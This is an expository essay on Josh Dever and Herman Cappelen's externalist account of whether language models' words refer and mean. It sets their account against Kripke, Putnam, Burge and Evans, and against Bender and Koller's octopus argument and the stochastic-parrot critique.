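# Josh Dever's externalism and the dispute over whether language models mean or refer

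## What could make a machine's words be about anything

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it can then write text of its own. If a user asks for the capital of France, it will normally write "Paris is the capital of France". Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the program has then said anything about Paris. Some think it has only put words in a likely order, and the reader supplies the connection to a city. Others think the program's word "Paris" is about Paris for much the same reason that a child's is: the word came from people who already used it as the city's name.

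Josh Dever, a philosopher of language at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the word is about Paris. He and Herman Cappelen, who founded the AI&Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, argue that what an AI system's words are about depends largely on the system's links to the world and to human speakers, and far less on its inner workings. Dever took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1998 and has written widely on how the meanings of sentences come from the meanings of their parts. He and Cappelen have published together since 2001. Nearly all of Dever's work on AI is joint, so it makes little sense to credit the views to either man alone. Besides books, they have given talks together, and *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen's list of his work in the field, includes one from London in June 2023 titled "ChatGPT Has Beliefs".

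### Four questions about one sentence

The disagreement over the Paris sentence covers four questions, and people often argue as if an answer to one settled the others:

- Does the sentence have a meaning in English?
- Do its words refer? Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, as between "Paris" and Paris.
- Does the model mean anything by the sentence? A human speaker normally has a communicative intent, something he or she means to get across.
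- Does the model understand the sentence?

Hardly anyone disputes that a language model's sentence about Paris has a meaning in English. It would be an English sentence even if a cat had typed it by walking over the keys. Reference takes more than that, since there is also a Paris in Texas, and a dictionary can't settle which town a given use of the name picks out. An opera singer who has learned a Czech role by ear sings words that mean something in Czech, and if the libretto mentions Prague, she has presumably sung the name of Prague. But she may mean nothing by the words and understand none of them.

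Matti Eklund, a philosopher who has written on Cappelen and Dever's work, assumes that AI systems use language. He treats the question of whether they really understand it as "orthogonal" to the question of how their words get their meanings.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) asked what could give an AI system's output its content, setting aside consciousness and whether "strong AI" is possible. They did not claim to have refuted the sceptic who regards all talk of machines "saying" things as loose talk. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they answer yes to all four questions and connect the answers. They start from what they regard as a plain observation: when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers it correctly. They then argue that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that answers questions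 performs speech acts, which are actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they leave consciousness out of this book as well. They ask only that these conditionals be reasonable inferences, not truths about the very nature of mind, so that an action counts as strong evidence of an intention behind it.

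A critic who thinks that ChatGPT only appears to understand will reject this argument's starting point, and Cappelen and Dever, who are well aware of this, spend several chapters defending it. Much of this may be unnecessary for showing only that ChatGPT's words refer. One could deny that ChatGPT understands anything and still accept that its "Paris" refers to Paris, provided that reference does not require understanding or intention. Whether it does is a question in metasemantics.

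### Externalism

Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and thoughts their meanings. It is a semantic fact that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, and metasemantics is the attempt to explain why. Cappelen and Dever illustrate what needs explaining by comparing the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with one of Alan Turing's socks. Unlike the sock, which can be worn or washed, the sentence is about something and can be true or false. Cappelen and Dever wrote the word "Paris" in Oslo, yet it was about a city in another country.

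One natural explanation of how a name refers is that the speaker has a description in mind, and the name refers to whatever fits it. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke attacked a careful version of this idea. In that version, each speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name, and the name refers to the one thing that has most of them, perhaps with some counting more than others.

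Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people have heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms can settle every arithmetical question). Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel" would then be talking about Schmidt, because he fits the description. Kripke thinks they would still be talking about Gödel and would be wrong about what he did. He also had real cases of this kind. People credit Giuseppe Peano with axioms for arithmetic that, as Kripke had heard, Richard Dedekind discovered first, but when they say "Peano" they are not talking about Dedekind.

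The description theory also has trouble with speakers who know very little about the person they name. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, and still use the name to talk about Feynman. A defender of the theory might say that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people attribute the proof". Kripke replies that this is circular, because if everyone means by "Gödel" only the man to whom everyone attributes the proof, nobody has yet said who that man is.

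In place of descriptions Kripke offered a picture with three parts:

1. Someone first gives the thing a name, in what Kripke calls an initial baptism. This can happen by pointing ("That is to be Alpha Centauri") or by means of a description.
2. The name passes from speaker to speaker. Parents talk about their baby to friends, the friends talk to others, and so on. This line of speakers is the communicative chain.
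3. A later speaker at the far end uses the name, and refers to whatever stands at the beginning of the chain.

The later speaker doesn't need to know much about the thing or remember who supplied the name, because reference depends on the actual chain through which the speaker got the name. Someone who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if he wrongly recalls getting the name from a man who uses it for a German spy.

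Kripke adds a condition on the second part of the picture, and this condition causes the most difficulty for machines. Whoever receives a name "must, I think, intend" to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he does not satisfy the condition. There is still a causal path from his use of the name back to the Emperor of the French, but it is the wrong sort, so a causal history is not enough by itself.

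Kripke said he was giving a better picture than the description theorists had, without giving necessary and sufficient conditions. He also said that his picture takes for granted the notion of intending to keep a reference. This leaves open whether the intention is essential to reference or is just how people happen to keep a name attached to its bearer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that language models' words can refer through the chains Kripke described, have to face this question, and so do Cappelen and Dever.

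Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made a similar case for words such as "water" and "gold". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose inhabitants are exact duplicates of us. The only difference is that the liquid in their rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that "water" still referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet had attached the word to the liquid around them and to whatever else is the same liquid. Finding out what that is might take any amount of investigation. Putnam concluded that meaning "just ain't in the head", since two speakers can be in the same psychological state while their words apply to different things.

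Not everyone shares the intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* covers critics including Eddy Zemach, who doubted that pointing at a river in 1750 could have singled out H2O and thought Putnam had simply stipulated that it did. Experimental philosophers who put such cases to people got differing answers.

Tyler Burge shifted attention from chemistry to other speakers. He imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis and one false one, that he has it in his thigh. The doctor tells him that this cannot be arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same behaviour throughout his life, in a community where "arthritis" also covers a disease of the muscles. When he complains of arthritis there, the doctor has nothing to correct. In Burge's view the two patients have different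 beliefs, although nothing inside them differs, because each has taken on responsibility for the conventions of his own community. Through such deference, a speaker can use a word with its full public meaning while leaving it to others to know exactly what that is. Putnam (1973) had described a similar idea, the division of linguistic labor, in which only some speakers can tell what a term applies to and the rest rely on them.

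Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reply that the patient's odd inferences are evidence that he has his own notion, which one might call "tharthritis", in both communities. Burge grants that people who half understand a word often have such a private notion as well, but he does not say how much a person must understand to have the public one.

The general view behind these cases is externalism, the idea that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as history, surroundings and community. Cappelen and Dever allow that a person's internal state may also help determine meaning, and deny only that it does so alone. The twins, the patient and the man who is wrong about Gödel all already speak a language and intend things by what they say. Their cases are good evidence that such people can refer to a thing while knowing very little about it, but are not by themselves evidence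 that a machine with no intentions could do the same.

### What internalists hold

Internalists hold that what goes on inside a speaker, whether a person or a machine, fixes what the speaker's words mean. David Chalmers imagines a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that feeds it the inputs a normal brain would get. Internalists find it plausible that this brain has the same thoughts as a normal one, even though it has never encountered any of the objects it seems to be thinking about.

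Internalists' main positive argument comes from psychology. The twins on the two planets reason and act alike, so whatever explains their behaviour would seem to be something they share. Moderate internalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Chalmers, concede to Putnam that one kind of content differs between the twins, but add a second, "narrow" kind that does not. For Chalmers, the shared content is conditional in form. Both twins are disposed to judge that if the local liquid turns out to be H2O then water is H2O, and that if it turns out to be XYZ then water is XYZ. Segal holds the more radical view that all content is narrow. Externalists object that what remains without the surroundings may be too thin to count as content. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, reported that there was no consensus and that a bare majority of philosophers in a 2009 survey called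 themselves externalists.

Machine meaning can be defended on internalist grounds, and externalists can still be sceptics about it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss a defence by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that does not rely on links between words and the world. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. They think such words get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts, and that a model can learn this web from text. Millière and Buckner worry that statistical correlations between words may only imitate the inferences that connect these concepts. An externalist, meanwhile, can doubt machine meaning by insisting on Kripke's intention condition.

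### Learning from text, and the debate since 2020

The makers of a language model begin with a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They give it a stretch of text and have it compute a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the connections so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to Millière and Buckner, the training text often contains trillions of words. After enough training, a model given "The capital of France is" will assign "Paris" a very high probability. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

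No one shows the model Paris during this process, but people wrote the text, and many of them had been to Paris or learned its name from someone who had. Sceptics stress the model's lack of contact with the city, while externalists stress the writers' connection to it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the sceptical case in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues gave critics the slogan "stochastic parrots". *Making AI Intelligible* came out the same year, before chatbots were in wide use, and its main example is an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant a score of 550. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Stairs 2023, *The Philosopher, the Bot, the Student, His Essay*). Mandelkern and Linzen circulated their paper in 2023 and published it in 2024. *Going Whole Hog*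 followed in April 2025. It uses ChatGPT as its main example and replies to the octopus thought experiment.

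## Cappelen and Dever's theory of how AI outputs get their content

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. When a woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, the bank runs her records through SmartCredit, gets a score of 550, and turns her down as a high credit risk. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why an applicant like Lucie got the score she did. Cappelen and Dever ask the more basic question of why the number 550 is about Lucie's credit at all, since the network only multiplies and adds numbers, as does a network that tells ducks from geese.

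### Alfred's objection

In the book's second chapter, Cappelen and Dever invent a sceptic, Alfred, who thinks the score "550" has only the content given to it by the people who wrote the program or the people at the bank who read it. In his view, SmartCredit itself means nothing by "550", so there is no AI content to explain.

Cappelen and Dever reply with the case of a perverse programmer, whose private intentions have nothing to do with the job the program does. Suppose one of SmartCredit's programmers had secretly decided that a low score would mean the applicant was left-handed. The bank would still be using a program trained on loan records, and it would be strange to tell Lucie that her score was really about which hand she uses. Similarly, a new clerk at the bank who thought 550 was an excellent score would be wrong, which would be impossible if the score meant whatever its readers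 took it to mean.

These replies work best against a simple version of Alfred's view. He could say instead that the score gets its meaning from the shared purpose of the bank, which wanted a program that would give it information about credit, and not from any one person's intentions. A red light gets its meaning from traffic law in the same way. The example of the perverse programmer doesn't count against that version. Cappelen and Dever concede at the start of the next chapter, "We didn't refute Alfred's content-scepticism", and go on to ask what would give SmartCredit's outputs their content if they have any.

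At the end of the book, they return to a related doubt: the score may only be evidence about Lucie, as smoke is evidence of fire, and have no content of its own. But the score can be wrong, which is a reason to think it does have content. If Lucie is in fact a safe borrower, SmartCredit has made a mistake about her, whereas smoke without a fire is not a mistake. Alfred would presumably answer that the bank made the mistake by trusting the program.

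### Environment, abstraction and knowledge

Cappelen and Dever build their theory on three claims, which they set out in chapter 4. The first is that the content of an AI system's output depends on its environment and the society around it, not on its computations. A version of Putnam's Twin Earth with networks in place of people illustrates this claim. Two networks have exactly the same connections, but programmers trained one on loan records and the other on hospital records that happened to contain the same numbers. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the output of one could be about credit and the output of the other about disease.

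They also claim that existing externalist theories are too human-centred to apply to SmartCredit as they stand. Kripke's speakers intend to use a name as others did, and Burge's patient takes on responsibility for his community's conventions. SmartCredit presumably does neither. Cappelen and Dever conclude that philosophers, who had only human speakers to study, built incidental human details into their theories, not that SmartCredit represents nothing. Their remedy, anthropocentric abstraction, is to take a theory that works for people, ask what job each part does, and replace the parts that apply only to people with something more general that does the same job.

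If one removes too much detail from Kripke's theory, only a causal connection remains, and then even smoke refers to fire. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a way to choose between more and less abstract versions of a theory. Their third claim provides one, adapted from an idea of Timothy Williamson's. Donald Davidson had advised interpreters to read other people so that most of their beliefs come out true. Williamson replaced truth with knowledge. On his view, the right interpretation is the one on which the people being interpreted know the most. But SmartCredit may know nothing under any interpretation, so Cappelen and Dever consider the interpreter's knowledge instead. They claim that the right theory of content for AI systems is the one that lets us gain the most knowledge from their outputs.

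This fits the reason banks would want such a program, but it is unclear how to measure the knowledge. "Lucie is a high credit risk" is worth knowing, though SmartCredit will sometimes be wrong about such things. It will almost never be wrong about whether "Lucie's records resemble those of people whom the bank marked as high risks", but that is less useful to know. An interpreter who wanted as many pieces of knowledge as possible might still prefer this second reading. Cappelen and Dever can partly answer this objection, since their principle is for choosing a general theory, not a flattering reading of each output. They still need a way to weigh a few useful pieces of knowledge against many safer but less useful ones.

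### Training in place of a naming event

Chapter 5 applies the method to the predicate "high risk", starting from Kripke's account of how a name is given and then passed on. SmartCredit fits neither part of this account. Nobody pointed to some risky borrowers and announced that the network's low scores would stand for what those borrowers had in common. The network also did not get the term from another speaker, intending to use it the same way.

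What job did the naming event do for Kripke? It anchored the name, that is, it tied the name to a thing, so that later uses of the name would be about that thing even if the speakers had false beliefs about it. Cappelen and Dever think that training can do this job for a neural network:

1. The programmers collect the records of past borrowers and label each one according to whether the borrower was a high risk.
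2. They give the network a record without its label, and the network produces a number, which one can read as the probability that this borrower is a high risk.
3. A scoring rule measures how far the number is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error.
4. After many rounds of this, the bank uses the network on people whose records have no label, such as Lucie.

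On this account, training ties the network's output to the property that the high-risk borrowers share. Nobody has to describe that property or know how the network detects it. As with Kripke's names, a connection to real cases replaces a description. Ostertag (2025) calls the chapter an attempt at a "de-anthropocentrized" natural history that could apply to AI tools.

The theory also needs a replacement for the intention to preserve reference, since the program at Lucie's bank has to keep representing whatever its training tied it to. The obvious candidate is copying. The bank installs a program with the same connections as the trained one, and the installed program has those connections because the trained one had them. This explains how the program keeps its content without anyone intending it to. But copying may not be enough for reference, because Kripke relied on the intention to distinguish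 the Emperor's name from the aardvark's.

Training also raises an old problem about acts of naming. Someone who points at a star also points at part of a galaxy, and something has to settle which of them gets the name. Likewise, the borrowers whom the programmers labelled as high risks share more than one property, since they may all have missed payments and may all have banked at the same few branches. Cappelen and Dever think part of the answer lies in the scoring rule, because it determines which errors training corrects most strongly.

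They compare two common scoring rules. If a borrower truly is a high risk and the network gives "high risk" a probability of *p*, the Brier score is 2(1 − *p*)², the sum of the squared errors for the two possible answers, "high risk" and "not high risk". The log-loss score is −log₁₀ *p*. For both, a lower score is better.

| Network's output for a truly high-risk borrower | Brier score | Log-loss score |
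|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

Both outputs are badly wrong. The second is less than two per cent worse than the first on the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, but 50 per cent worse on log-loss, which has no upper limit. Being confidently wrong about even a few borrowers therefore greatly worsens a network's log-loss.

This can determine which of two networks the training favours. Suppose there are ten high-risk borrowers, one of whom is unusual, perhaps because she is self-employed. One network gives the nine ordinary borrowers a 0.9 probability of being high-risk and the unusual one 0.001. The other gives all ten 0.6. The first network has the better Brier total (about 2.18 against 3.2), but the second has the better log-loss total (about 2.22 against 3.41). A programmer who used the Brier score might therefore get a network that responds to something narrower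 than high risk, such as high risk among salaried people. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the choice of scoring rule can change which property the network represents.

The conclusion depends on the limits of real training. Both scores are best on average when the network's output equals the true proportion of high risks among borrowers of that kind, so a network with unlimited data and unlimited room to adjust would learn to give the same outputs under either rule. One could also say that both networks represent high risk and that the first is worse at recognising it in the self-employed. Externalists say the same about people who are wrong about Gödel or arthritis. Cappelen and Dever need a way to distinguish a network that is wrong about high risk from one that is right about something else, and the scoring rule alone is not enough to do this.

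### Lucie, and a claim about her

So far SmartCredit has at most a predicate. To say something about Lucie, it must also refer to her, so in chapter 6 Cappelen and Dever turn from Kripke to Gareth Evans. Evans was troubled by names that had changed bearers. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, although every later speaker meant to use it as others did. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. If most of the information associated with "Madagascar", including the most important parts, comes from the island, then the island is the dominant source, and people who use the name are talking about the island.

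The idea applies fairly well to a bank's computer. SmartCredit has a file with an income, an address and a payment history, and the score is about whoever is the dominant source of that file. If the bank has mixed in one late payment by another customer, the score is still about Lucie, though it may be unfair to her. If a clerk has put nearly all of another customer's history under Lucie's name, the score is arguably about the other customer. No one has to intend anything for the score to be about someone, which may be why Evans's theory needs less alteration than Kripke's.

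A reference to Lucie and a predicate are not enough to make a claim, since a piece of paper with "Lucie" and "high risk" written on it might be a list. A human speaker who says that Lucie is a high risk applies the predicate to her, and philosophers often treat this as an act of the mind. In chapter 7, Cappelen and Dever suggest that function can explain how an AI system applies a predicate. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, and it needs no intentions to have that function. Similarly, SmartCredit could apply "high risk" to Lucie because its history has given it the function of sorting borrowers.

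Training provides part of that history, since it keeps the adjustments that reduce error. But the programmers and the bank also wanted a program that sorted borrowers, and this surely helps explain its function. Alfred can now reply with his improved view that the score has its content only because of a purpose people share. Cappelen and Dever could accept much of this, since they are externalists and think that society helps give the output its content. They would disagree with him about whether the content then belongs to the output or only to the people.

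Cappelen and Dever draw on three different theories to explain one short sentence, using Kripke for the predicate, Evans for the name and theories of function for joining them. Nikhil Mahant, who reviewed the book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, says it provides "high-level, framework observations" about how an account of AI content should proceed. That seems fair. The book shows more convincingly that one can adapt externalist theories to machines than that these particular adaptations are right.

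### When the label is only more text

SmartCredit's programmers knew which of their past borrowers had been high risks. A language model gets no such information in its main phase of training, where the "label" on each example is just the next token in the text. The training algorithm scores the model, usually by log-loss, on the probability it gives to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". What the successful cases have in common is a fact about text, that people who write those words tend to continue with "Paris". So if we apply chapter 5 literally, training seems to tie the model's output to the word rather than the city, which is an awkward result for an externalist.

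One can avoid this by giving training a smaller role. "Paris" does not need a new anchor, because people in France attached the name to the city long ago, and the model could get the word from them, as a child does. Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at Dever's university, defend a version of this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), arguing that even sentences no human has written may inherit their meaning from human text. They think the idea has trouble with a new name that a model produces for a new thing, because there is no earlier use to inherit from. If words are inherited, Kripke's intention condition must again be met, and Cappelen and Dever's account of anchoring does not explain how a model meets it for words it takes from people.

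Evans's theory is easier to apply to language models. Most of the sentences containing "Paris" in a training set come from people writing about the French capital, and far fewer from people writing about the town in Texas. The French capital is therefore the dominant source of the information the model associates with the name. The model gets this information second-hand, as people do with most of what they know about cities they have never visited.

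The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot is a little more like SmartCredit's. People rank the model's answers, and they will normally mark down an answer that says Lyon is the capital of France, so the ranking depends partly on which city is the capital. It also depends on what the raters like and what they fail to notice. And it would be odd if "Paris" began to refer to Paris only once people ranked the model's answers, since the model could already complete the sentence about France's capital correctly.

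Perhaps the most useful idea in the 2021 book is its principle about the interpreter's knowledge. Readers can learn some geography from the model's sentence if they take it as a claim about France, but only how people write if they take it as a forecast of the next word. This favours a theory on which the sentence is about France. Alfred will notice that the argument relies heavily on the readers' interests.

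### Alien contents

In their earlier work, Cappelen and Dever made human theories of meaning more abstract to find ways in which an AI system could mean what we would mean by the same words. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), a handbook chapter they posted online in January 2022, they suggest that AI systems may instead have contents that no human language can express, and may need a fundamentally different kind of metasemantics. They call much of the chapter exploratory and argue only that this is possible.

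Their main example is a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody can find out why. Researchers give a data-mining system all the data they have, including medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and GPS traces. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we have no word for it and could not easily describe it with the words we have. Even then, we would know that the system was sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing we could recognise as a name or a predicate.

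Cappelen and Dever deny that a language model escapes this worry just because it writes English. A program that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be using our words to express contents of its own, and ruling that out would take a controversial argument in metasemantics. They say that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, "if it means anything by its outputs", might mean something that can't be true or false, perhaps something like a constraint on probabilities.

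Here the chapter is in some tension with the book. Mahant says the book's "essential premise" is that the outputs of AI systems seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences, but in the chapter Cappelen and Dever give reasons not to trust this appearance. The principle about the interpreter's knowledge might ease the tension, since we can learn little from contents we cannot grasp. But then the principle favours familiar contents from the start, and we would want some reason to think this is more than wishful thinking.

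If there are alien contents, we cannot translate them, because we have nothing to translate them into. Cappelen and Dever describe two other ways of coping. One is bridging, in which we find a content of our own that is close enough to be useful. For example, a verbal description of a painting conveys only some of what the painting shows. People do something similar when they take "ouch" to mean "I am in pain", although a cry expresses pain rather than reporting it.

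The other is integration, in which we learn to use the alien content ourselves. We might introduce a new word, "gloobish", for whatever the data-mining system has found, and defer to the system about what is gloobish. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this. The word could be short for a description that mentions the system, such as "the feature the system detects whenever a red light comes on", in which case we are partly talking about the system. Or the system could fix which property the word stands for without being part of its meaning, much as a patient can defer to doctors about arthritis without "arthritis" meaning "what doctors call arthritis". Only in the second case would we have acquired the system's own concept. People would then be borrowing a word's meaning from a machine, whereas externalists usually discuss borrowing in the other direction.

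Cappelen and Dever have since returned to language models and to more familiar meanings, and in *Going Whole Hog* they no longer start from a theory of content. They also wrote "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" for *Communicating with AI* (2026), a collection that Cappelen edited with Rachel Sterken. In the same collection, two opponents, Hattiangadi and Schoubye, argue in "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless" (2025) that literal meaning requires intentions that language models lack, and that an externalist cannot make up for the missing intentions by appealing to deference.

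## The octopus and the stochastic parrot, and Cappelen and Dever's reply

By 2020, researchers had begun to write that language models such as Google's BERT "understood" text. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller thought this was an overstatement. Their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argues that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds.

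They define meaning precisely. Let E be the expressions of a language and I the communicative intents that speakers can have. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller's meaning relation M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand e is to work out i from it. The intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays the same across occasions of use, and they hold that it too connects expressions to things outside language.

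The argument relies on this definition. A language model's training text contains only members of E. The model never encounters the intents or the window, so it cannot learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it trains on. The definition is respectable, though an opponent could object that it makes a speaker's intent part of meaning. It would be unfair to dismiss the argument as a failure to notice how clever the models are.

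### The octopus, the bear and the Java programs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

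This works for small talk. A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O says it too, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller think the reply is meaningful only because A gives it a meaning. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, because this requires connecting the words with real things, and its failure would expose the deception.

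Bender and Koller's second example is a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets no compiler and no sample inputs with their outputs. Bender and Koller think it could not work out what a program will output, because what a program does is not in its text. Some readers pointed out that published code contains unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn something from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Java is in one way a poor stand-in for English, since a program's output is often text and can appear in the training data, while physical objects such as coconuts cannot.

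The octopus story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Unlike Searle's man, who is never found out, the octopus eventually gives itself away. Bender and Koller therefore made a prediction, which Searle did not, about what systems that learn only from form will be unable to do.

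### What the parrot slogan asserts

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopt the conclusion about form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the social harms of large models. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probabilities with which forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They say there is no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind the text, and that there could not be, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

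Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a model's text makes sense to us because coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People constantly guess at each other's beliefs and intentions when they talk. They do the same when they read a letter from a stranger, forming a rough picture of who wrote it and what the writer takes for granted. Readers bring this habit to a model's text, and so they find an intent where there is none.

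The habit can do harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and readers took it for what he had meant to say. Bender, Gebru and colleagues are particularly worried that model-written text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. They say that steering a model towards certain topics does not give it a communicative intent, and they suggest testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

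### Performance and meaning

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" It also could not complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they suggested that no pure language model could. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text alone and announced the same year, disproved this, since it could add two-digit numbers. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, write working Java and can often predict what a program will print without running it. The 2021 paper explained high test scores by saying that models exploit accidental cues in the questions. That was a fair point about BERT, but it does not explain how later models solve new problems.

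None of this refutes the claim about meaning. If meaning requires communicative intents, a system could give perfect advice about bears and mean nothing by it, just as Searle's man gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them. But a critic who now says this has given up part of the original argument, in which the bear example was supposed to show that a lack of meaning would make a practical difference. The critic then needs some other reason to think that anything is missing.

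The claim that there is no "model of the world" behind the text is easier to test. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 and D6. The training data included neither the rules nor a board, yet the model mostly produced legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. So a model can learn a good deal from form about the situation that the form describes. Bender and Koller could reply that the model has learned a structure and that only the researchers connect it with a board and counters. An externalist might agree that something outside the model has to make that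 connection.

Bender has not softened her view. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that AI "does not actually answer your questions" and cannot make mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported by The Student Life in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball.

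If this remark is about how often models are right, it is not credible, because models pass exams that a Magic 8 ball could not. She may instead mean that nothing in the process aims at truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that millions of people wrote the training text, mostly trying to say true things, and that training keeps the adjustments that make the model write as they did. It is therefore no accident that the model writes many truths. They add that this history gives the model the aim of telling the truth, as a heart's history gives the heart its aim. One could accept their explanation of why the model writes many truths without accepting this further claim.

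### Text that already refers

Cappelen and Dever reply to the octopus in chapter 7 of *Going Whole Hog*, which discusses eight things that ChatGPT supposedly lacks. The second is "semantic grounding", a connection between its words and the world. They first argue that people wrote the training text about things like Paris, whiskey and Plato, using words that already referred to them, so a model that learns from the text is causally connected, through the writers, to what they wrote about. Cappelen and Dever can themselves write about the Tianzi mountains in China, though neither has been there. They admit that text stands between the model and the world, but point out that our sense organs also stand between us and the world.

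In the octopus story, Bender and Koller say that O could not "pick out the referent of a word" if someone showed it several objects. Cappelen and Dever call this test "an insane standard". Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he used both words perfectly well. Even someone who thinks that names refer through descriptions can admit that a speaker may have the right description in mind but fail to recognise the person it fits.

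They are right about this, but Bender and Koller could drop the remark and keep the definition, which concerns intents, not recognising objects. Cappelen and Dever don't address that definition when they discuss the octopus. Their reply has to come from the book's main argument, where they infer that ChatGPT has intentions from the fact that it answers questions. If that inference is sound, ChatGPT does intend to communicate something when it writes about Paris, and externalism explains how this could be about the city even though the model has never been there.

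The externalist half of this reply would not be enough by itself. The octopus is also causally connected to coconuts, since the messages it overheard came from people who had handled them. An externalist who required only a causal connection would have to say that the octopus refers to coconuts too. Cappelen and Dever say, "We don't have a view about the octopus and we don't need to."

Cappelen and Dever also acknowledge a gap between being exposed to a text and being told what it says. Their example is ChatGPT's knowledge that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They argue that the training text could not have told ChatGPT this, because ChatGPT did not yet understand English during training. The causal connection must therefore come before any understanding, and something else has to explain how the understanding develops. Their case against Bender and Koller thus depends heavily on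 the observation that ChatGPT does understand and answer questions.

### Whether users are good witnesses

According to Cappelen and Dever, hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and think that it understands their questions, although they know that it has no body and did not grow up among us. Cappelen and Dever think this evidence easily outweighs the reactions of some linguists and philosophers to what they call a "weird little story" about an octopus. They say it also outweighs reactions to the Chinese Room.

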